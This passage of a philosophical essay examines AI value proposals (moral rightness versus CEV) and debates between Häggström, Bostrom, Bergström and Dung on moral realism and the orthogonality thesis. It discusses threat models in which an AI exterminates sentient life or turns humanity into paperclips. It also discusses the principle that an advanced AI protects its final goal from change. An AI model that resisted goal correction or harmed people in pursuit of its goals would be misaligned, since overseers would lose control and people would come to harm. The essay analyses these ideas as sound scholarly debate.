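Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that an arrangement can be attractive in advance and still be impermissible to carry out. They suggest asking whether we would accept the same treatment of non-digital minds in similar circumstances. Häggström's murder comparison is a crude version of that test, and their essay does not settle whether the preserve would pass it. In a later draft, *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (2024), Bostrom warns that caring only about the welfare of humans and other earthly beings may be objectionable, and compares it to selfishness. That objection hardly applies to people who keep one galaxy and give away the rest.

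### If every life contains more suffering than pleasure

In a further footnote, Häggström imagines an AI that discovers that hedonistic utilitarianism is true and that every sentient being always experiences more suffering than pleasure. Any inhabited world then has a negative total, so the best possible world is one without sentient beings, which scores zero. The AI would therefore try to exterminate all sentient life. Häggström acknowledges that many people, himself included, report being mostly happy, but he sees no reason why evolution could not have given us highly delusional views of our own happiness.

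This argument does not show that an empty universe would be best, because that requires that no possible mind could have more pleasure than suffering. Evolution might have deceived humans and other animals, but it would not have shaped minds that an AI designed from scratch to feel pleasure. If even one such design had more pleasure than suffering, the best universe would be full of copies of it, though we would all still die.

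If that were so, the Milky Way compromise could not be defended as achieving 99.99% of the available good, because the best possible total would be zero and the preserve would add a large amount of suffering. One commenter on Grace's post, who liked the idea of dividing the galaxies between moral systems, noticed a similar problem. A civilisation devoted to noble struggle might produce more suffering than happiness, and people who care above all about preventing suffering would object to it in any galaxy.

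### When people do not want what is right

Bostrom accepts that the moral rightness proposal might not give us what we would choose even "if we were brighter and better informed". If his own preference for the preserve survived reflection, and most people came to share it, a CEV-based AI would leave us the Milky Way, and perhaps much more. This is a strong reason to prefer CEV, but according to the moral theory in his example, such an AI would be doing something terribly wrong on our behalf.

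Grace thinks that we may not need to choose between wishes and morality in advance. To the extent that people care about objective morality, an AI following CEV would investigate it and take the result into account. But morality would then have only as much influence as our extrapolated selves allowed, which will not satisfy someone who believes that the right action should prevail regardless. Kazeev and Phan also want constraints that extrapolated wishes cannot override, but these have an "objectivity of means, not of ends", so an AI bound by them would have no duty to make hedonium.

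In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) returns to the preserve and calls it "an astonishing compromise". He describes the builders' dilemma as a choice between what is best for humanity and what is best for the universe, and does not resolve it. The builders would face this dilemma only if they could choose the AI's values. If any sufficiently intelligent machine would discover the moral truth and act on it, and that truth were hedonistic utilitarianism, then building a superintelligence would doom us whatever goal we gave it, CEV included.

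### If there is no moral truth

Bostrom and Häggström both consider what the AI should do if it finds no moral truth. Bostrom suggests that it should switch to CEV or shut itself down if it considers this sufficiently probable. Häggström, who is inclined to think there is no objective morality, suggests a shutdown or "some other default action that we have judged to be harmless." In an endnote, Bostrom also considers the case in which every feasible action has a better alternative, as in the endless series of futures in Häggström's argument against CEV. The AI could then settle for an action astronomically better than the best one any human would have chosen.

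The result depends on what "sufficiently probable" means. Suppose the builders set the threshold at 90%, and the AI becomes 80% sure that there is no moral truth and 20% sure that hedonistic consequentialism is true. The AI does not take the default action, because 80% is below the threshold. If there is no moral truth, nothing it does is wrong, so only the 20% chance that hedonistic consequentialism is true gives it a moral reason to act. It might then make hedonium because of a theory it thinks is probably false. Bostrom advises starting cautiously, with the fallback covering almost every contingency and the moral goal applying only in cases the builders feel they fully understand.

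If Häggström is right that there is no objective morality, and the AI recognises this, it would use its fallback. Switching to CEV would bring back his doubts about whether human values can be made coherent, and a shutdown would again leave humanity without a plan.

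## Whether there is a moral truth to find

In the last chapter of *Here Be Dragons*, Häggström gives his reasons for doubting that there is an objective morality, which two reviewers dispute. He accepts Hume's law (page 226), the principle that no conclusion about what ought to be follows from facts alone. For example, the fact that an experiment could wipe out humanity does not by itself imply that anyone ought to stop it. In the eighth instalment of Debunking Denialism's *Harbingers of Doom*, Karlsson reports that Häggström gets from facts to an "ought" by adding a value to the argument (page 227), which in this example could be that humanity should survive.

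Hume's law leaves open whether any such premise is objectively true. Moral realism is the view that some moral statements are true whatever anyone thinks or wants. According to Bergström, Häggström rejects it on page 228 because he thinks we can explain the apparent empirical evidence for an objective morality better without one. For instance, murder horrifies nearly everyone, but evolution could have produced that horror whether or not murder is objectively wrong.

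### Opposing what is wrong only by one's own standards

Karlsson describes Häggström as a tentative metaethical relativist (pages 227–228 and footnote 495). On this view, moral statements are true or false only relative to someone's standards. But Häggström rejects relativism as a guide to conduct. He is willing to oppose practices that violate his own standards, including female genital mutilation and sending messages to extraterrestrials.

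Karlsson thinks this makes as much sense as saying that no colour is objectively the prettiest and then opposing people who like blue. The comparison is misleading, because a taste for blue usually harms nobody, while genital mutilation harms a child. Someone who wants children to be safe has a reason to intervene, whether or not that wish matches an objective truth. Häggström can also appeal to Hume's law. "There is no objective morality" is a claim about how things are, so it does not imply that we ought to tolerate what other people do. That conclusion needs a value premise, which Häggström can reject.

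If a supporter of genital mutilation has all the facts right and reasons consistently from different values, Häggström can still oppose that person but cannot say that they have overlooked a moral truth. Karlsson thinks such supporters hardly exist, because every argument for genital mutilation so far has contained a false empirical premise or a fallacy. That may be true, and it would make many moral disputes easier to settle, but a relativist can point out false premises too.

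Häggström has not answered Karlsson on this, but he answered a similar complaint in his 2021 paper on the philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon. They had suggested that people who worry about AI without being moral realists could not discuss whose ethics is better. Häggström calls this "a pretty bad straw man" and says that he debates the pros and cons of ethical positions almost daily. He cites Simon Blackburn, who thinks that "it is true that it is raining" means no more than "it is raining", and that moral realists often do little more than thump the table and add "it is true that" to a moral claim. Blackburn is as certain as they are that stomping on babies is wrong.

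Karlsson also objects that the gap between facts and values is an illusion. He argues that the mind is what the brain does, so values must reduce to facts about brains, bodies and their surroundings. He thinks the alternative is something supernatural. He adds that Hume never proved his law and only complained that other writers did not justify their conclusions about what ought to be.

Häggström could accept that values are in the brain. A perfect brain scan might show that one person values an old custom and another values a child's safety, but it would not show which of them is right. Karlsson has explained what it is to value something, which is different from that thing being valuable. Karlsson also says that science weighs evidence and does not need its conclusions to follow deductively. This is a fair warning against expecting too much of Hume's law, but he does not show how evidence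 about brains would settle a conflict between two people's values.

### Whether moral truth would leave evidence

Bergström's objection is more damaging. If moral judgements are not empirical, as Hume's law suggests, we should expect no empirical evidence for an objective morality even if one exists. The absence of such evidence is therefore not evidence against it. He asks whether Häggström, as a mathematician, has any empirical evidence for objective mathematical truths.

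Bayes' rule, which Häggström the statistician uses professionally, makes the objection precise. Let M be the claim that there is an objective morality and E everything we observe. Then

P(M | E) / P(not M | E) = [P(E | M) / P(E | not M)] × [P(M) / P(not M)].

If moral truths make no difference to what we observe, the fraction in the first square brackets equals 1. Someone who starts out thinking M is as likely as not should still think so after looking at all the evidence. Häggström can reply that a world without moral truths is simpler and so deserves a higher probability from the start. That is a respectable argument, but it doesn't rely on the evidence.

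Bergström infers the absence of evidence from Hume's law slightly too quickly. Under that law, facts do not entail moral conclusions, but a moral truth might still help to explain a fact. A realist might say that slaves rebelled partly because slavery was unjust. Häggström could answer that the slaves' suffering and their belief that slavery was unjust explain the rebellion just as well, and his argument would have some force against this kind of realist.

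The comparison with mathematics is harder for Häggström to dismiss. In a 2019 exchange with the physicist Ulf Danielsson, he defended mathematical Platonism, the view that mathematical objects exist independently of us. He insisted that the sequence of prime numbers exists regardless of humans or anything physical, and asked how a lump of matter could affect whether there are infinitely many primes. So he already believes in objective truths that no observation could reveal, and he can't exclude moral truths just because they are unobservable.

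In the same exchange, Häggström predicted that any sufficiently advanced civilisation, in our universe or another, would recognise the primes in a message of about a thousand bits. It is much less clear that aliens would recognise the Ten Commandments as correct. Mathematicians also have proofs, which normally end disagreement, whereas moral philosophers have been disagreeing for millennia. This is a better argument for Häggström than the lack of empirical evidence, but it is not conclusive because some truths may be very hard to find.

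Bergström (2020) defends a weakened moral realism that takes account of persistent disagreement. On his view, some moral judgements are true and others are neither true nor false, a combination he concedes is inelegant. If he is right, an AI looking for moral truth would find answers to some questions, but others would have no answer.

Häggström's known replies to Bergström are about other topics. A footnote by Bergström mentions a blog comment from April 2016 about experts' views of an intelligence explosion and about the Chinese room, John Searle's thought experiment on whether a computer can understand language. Häggström's January 2022 reply to a later article by Bergström is also about the Chinese room.

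### What makes survival good

Bergström also asks how Häggström knows that humanity's survival is desirable, since the book is meant to promote research that would make survival more likely. He guesses that Häggström would admit that he does not know. Evolution may explain why most people value survival, but by Hume's law that does not show that survival is valuable. Bergström suggests that if majority opinion is enough, perhaps we should vote on it.

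A relativist can treat the book's advice to support the research as conditional on wanting humanity to survive. Most readers do want this, so the advice applies to nearly everyone it needs to. But Bergström is right that the book needs an argument for anyone who does not share the premise. He points out that survival could be bad if future generations lived in war, disease and poverty, and that conscious robots might be so much happier than humans that replacing us would be "bingo" from a hedonist's standpoint.

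Moral realism alone would not resolve Häggström's objection. A realist who believes there is a truth about the value of survival still has to find out what it is, and it might favour the robots. Häggström can at least say that he does not share the hedonist's standard, although by his own account he cannot say the hedonist is mistaken.

### What "right" means if CEV is the guide

Yudkowsky has a theory of what moral words mean, separate from his proposal for what to build. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* explains "right" as the result of a logical function that our brains compute imperfectly. The function starts from what we value now and extrapolates it much as CEV would.

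The model for moral truth here is counting. Six apples on a table have no tags that read "6", yet there are six of them even if nobody looks, and someone who counts seven is wrong. A drug that makes you see seven does not add an apple. In the same way, a pill that makes you want to murder children would not make it right to murder them. But if a trustworthy superintelligence told you that after enough thought you would not want to eat cows, you would have learned something about whether it is right to eat them.

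The philosopher G. E. Moore's open question argument seems to count against defining "good" as what we would want after reflection. On his argument, the two cannot mean the same thing, because we can sensibly ask whether what we would want after reflection is really good. Arbital replies that the two could be identical without this being obvious, and that a person might have to think for a long time to see it. Similarly, anyone can understand what it means to count the grains of sand on a beach, although the number is not obvious.

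Arbital calls the theory a form of moral realism because there is a fact about how right something is. But the function is fixed separately for each person at a particular time. Suppose that Anna, fully extrapolated, would reject eating cows and Ben would not. "Eating cows is wrong" is then true when Anna says it and false when Ben does, and neither has made a mistake. This is very close to the relativism Häggström tentatively accepts, so his disagreement with Arbital may be mainly about whether to call it realism.

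People can also support CEV without accepting Yudkowsky's theory of meaning. If the question of what humanity would want after reflection has a definite answer, that answer is a matter of fact. By Hume's law, a builder needs a value premise to conclude that an AI ought to act on it. Wanting people's considered wishes to prevail could supply that premise. Bostrom evidently thinks CEV doesn't require moral realism, since he offers it as one fallback for an AI that finds no moral truth. *Taking Turing by Surprise?* (2018) objects that Bostrom wrongly assumes here that ethical objectivity requires moral realism.

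### Why realism would help people agree

Without moral realism, CEV's supporters lose a reason to expect everyone's reflection to lead to the same answer. In his 2021 paper, Häggström presents an idea from AI researcher Stuart Armstrong that helps explain why. An agent that revises its goals follows a path through the space of possible goals. If the orthogonality thesis is right, almost any goal could be the end point of such a path. If every sufficiently intelligent agent discovers the moral truth and adopts it, there is only one end point. There could also be an intermediate number, or none if the paths never settle.

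Häggström is describing AIs, but the idea applies equally to people whose views are being extrapolated. Suppose each person's view on a moral question is a number. If the truth is 0 and each round of reflection halves the distance to it, people who start at 8 and −8 will be within 0.02 of each other after ten rounds. If there is no truth, and reflection halves the distance to 1 for anyone with a positive number and to −1 for anyone with a negative one, people who start at 0.1 and −0.1 will end up almost 2 apart, even though they nearly agreed at first.

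Human beings might converge even without a moral truth, because they have similar brains and a shared evolutionary history. That convergence would be a fact about our species, and someone would have to establish it. Realism does not guarantee agreement either, because people might be unable to discover the truth. On Bergström's weakened version of realism, they could agree on every moral question that has an answer and still disagree on the rest.

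### A machine that discovers the truth and acts on it

In a footnote to his 2014 post on the moral rightness proposal, Häggström raises the possibility that some unknown principle of nature ensures that any sufficiently intelligent creature discovers objective morality and acts on it. He says Bostrom does not consider this possibility. Häggström has often heard the idea from people new to thinking about superintelligence. He guesses that it is false, but does not find it implausible enough to rule out. If it were true, the orthogonality thesis would be false, and so would Bostrom's principle that a sufficiently advanced AI will protect its final goal from change.

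Häggström returned to the matter in *Challenges to the Omohundro-Bostrom framework for AI motivations*, which *Foresight* published online in October 2018. He examines four challenges there: moral realism, self-referential contradictions, a problem from Tegmark about defining goals in physics, and the messiness of human motivation. He concludes that they are "far from conclusive" but are a reason for caution about predictions based on the theory.

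His 2021 paper restates the argument. Häggström imagines a superintelligence whose only goal is to win at Go. It could work out that killing everyone would break the Ten Commandments and be unmoved, because it cares about Go. Even if the Commandments were objectively true, two more conditions would have to hold before the machine was sure to obey them:

- Any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn what the true morality is. Häggström calls this moral cognitivism, a term that more often means only that moral statements can be true or false.
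- Any sufficiently intelligent agent that knows the true morality is compelled to act on it. This is a strong form of moral internalism.

Häggström calls the whole combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order" and is sceptical of it, but he admits that it exposes a circularity in his own defence of the orthogonality thesis. He had argued that an AI that gave up paperclips for a worthier goal could never have had paperclips as its final goal. That argument assumes stable final goals are possible, which is part of what he was trying to defend.

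Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024), presents Häggström's 2018 argument as combining moral realism, internalism and the rejection of moral scepticism. He notes that the first two are reasonably popular. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, 65.35% of specialists in metaethics accepted or leaned towards realism, and 41.18% internalism. If the two opinions were independent, about 27% would hold both. Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to reject internalism, so the real figure is probably lower. Many internalists hold only that moral judgements motivate people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and a superintelligence might be neither.

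Dung's main reply applies even to strong internalism. He imagines a professor of ethics who gives excellent moral advice but has no inclination to follow it. A strong internalist can accept that such a person could exist, but would say that the professor is not making genuine moral judgements, because a genuine one would motivate. Likewise, a superintelligence could state that killing is wrong and then turn everyone into paperclips. Internalism would imply only that its statement was not a sincere moral judgement, which Dung says is "not comforting."

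Häggström's argument is still valid. If intelligence guarantees moral knowledge and moral knowledge guarantees moral action, a superintelligence will act morally. But Dung shows that internalism, as philosophers usually understand it, makes it harder for intelligence to guarantee moral knowledge. If genuine moral judgement requires the right motivation, an agent without that motivation could be brilliant at everything else and never make such a judgement. The popularity of internalism is therefore poor evidence for the Tall Order.

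Dung adds evidence from existing AI. Developers can train a system to excel at almost any reward, including pointless ones, such as a video-game score that it maximises by moving in circles. He leaves open whether a superintelligence's much wider abilities would restrict what it could want.

More recent writers still make the optimistic prediction. *Against Coercion* (2026) holds that if moral realism is true and a future AI is a genuine moral agent, it will align with objective values whatever its designers want. This prediction depends mostly on the AI being a genuine moral agent, because such an agent already acts on moral reasons. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) treats it as a separate premise that AIs that know about morality will choose to act on it. The paper warns that even if they do, an AI that followed Kant might refuse to lie to us or kill us and still not care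 whether we flourish.

If the Tall Order held, it would also apply to extrapolated people once they became intelligent enough. CEV would then give the same answer as the moral rightness proposal, except where morality permits more than one choice. But builders would not need CEV to get a moral machine, since any superintelligence would become moral on its own.

Yudkowsky considers it dangerous to count on this. Arbital warns developers against assuming that AIs will do what is right by default, and describes a paperclip maximiser that makes no error about what is right but simply does not care. *Superintelligence 9* expresses some sympathy for the idea that moral beliefs motivate, but recommends proceeding "as if" the orthogonality thesis were true, because the truth is uncertain and the stakes are high.

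Häggström reaches a similar conclusion with probabilities. Suppose the risk of an AI catastrophe is 50% if the Tall Order is false and zero if it is true. A 20% chance that it is true would reduce the overall risk to 40%. These figures are illustrative. In 2021, Häggström's own estimate of the risk was about 10% over the next hundred years, and he stressed that by a "nonzero" risk he did not mean a tiny one.
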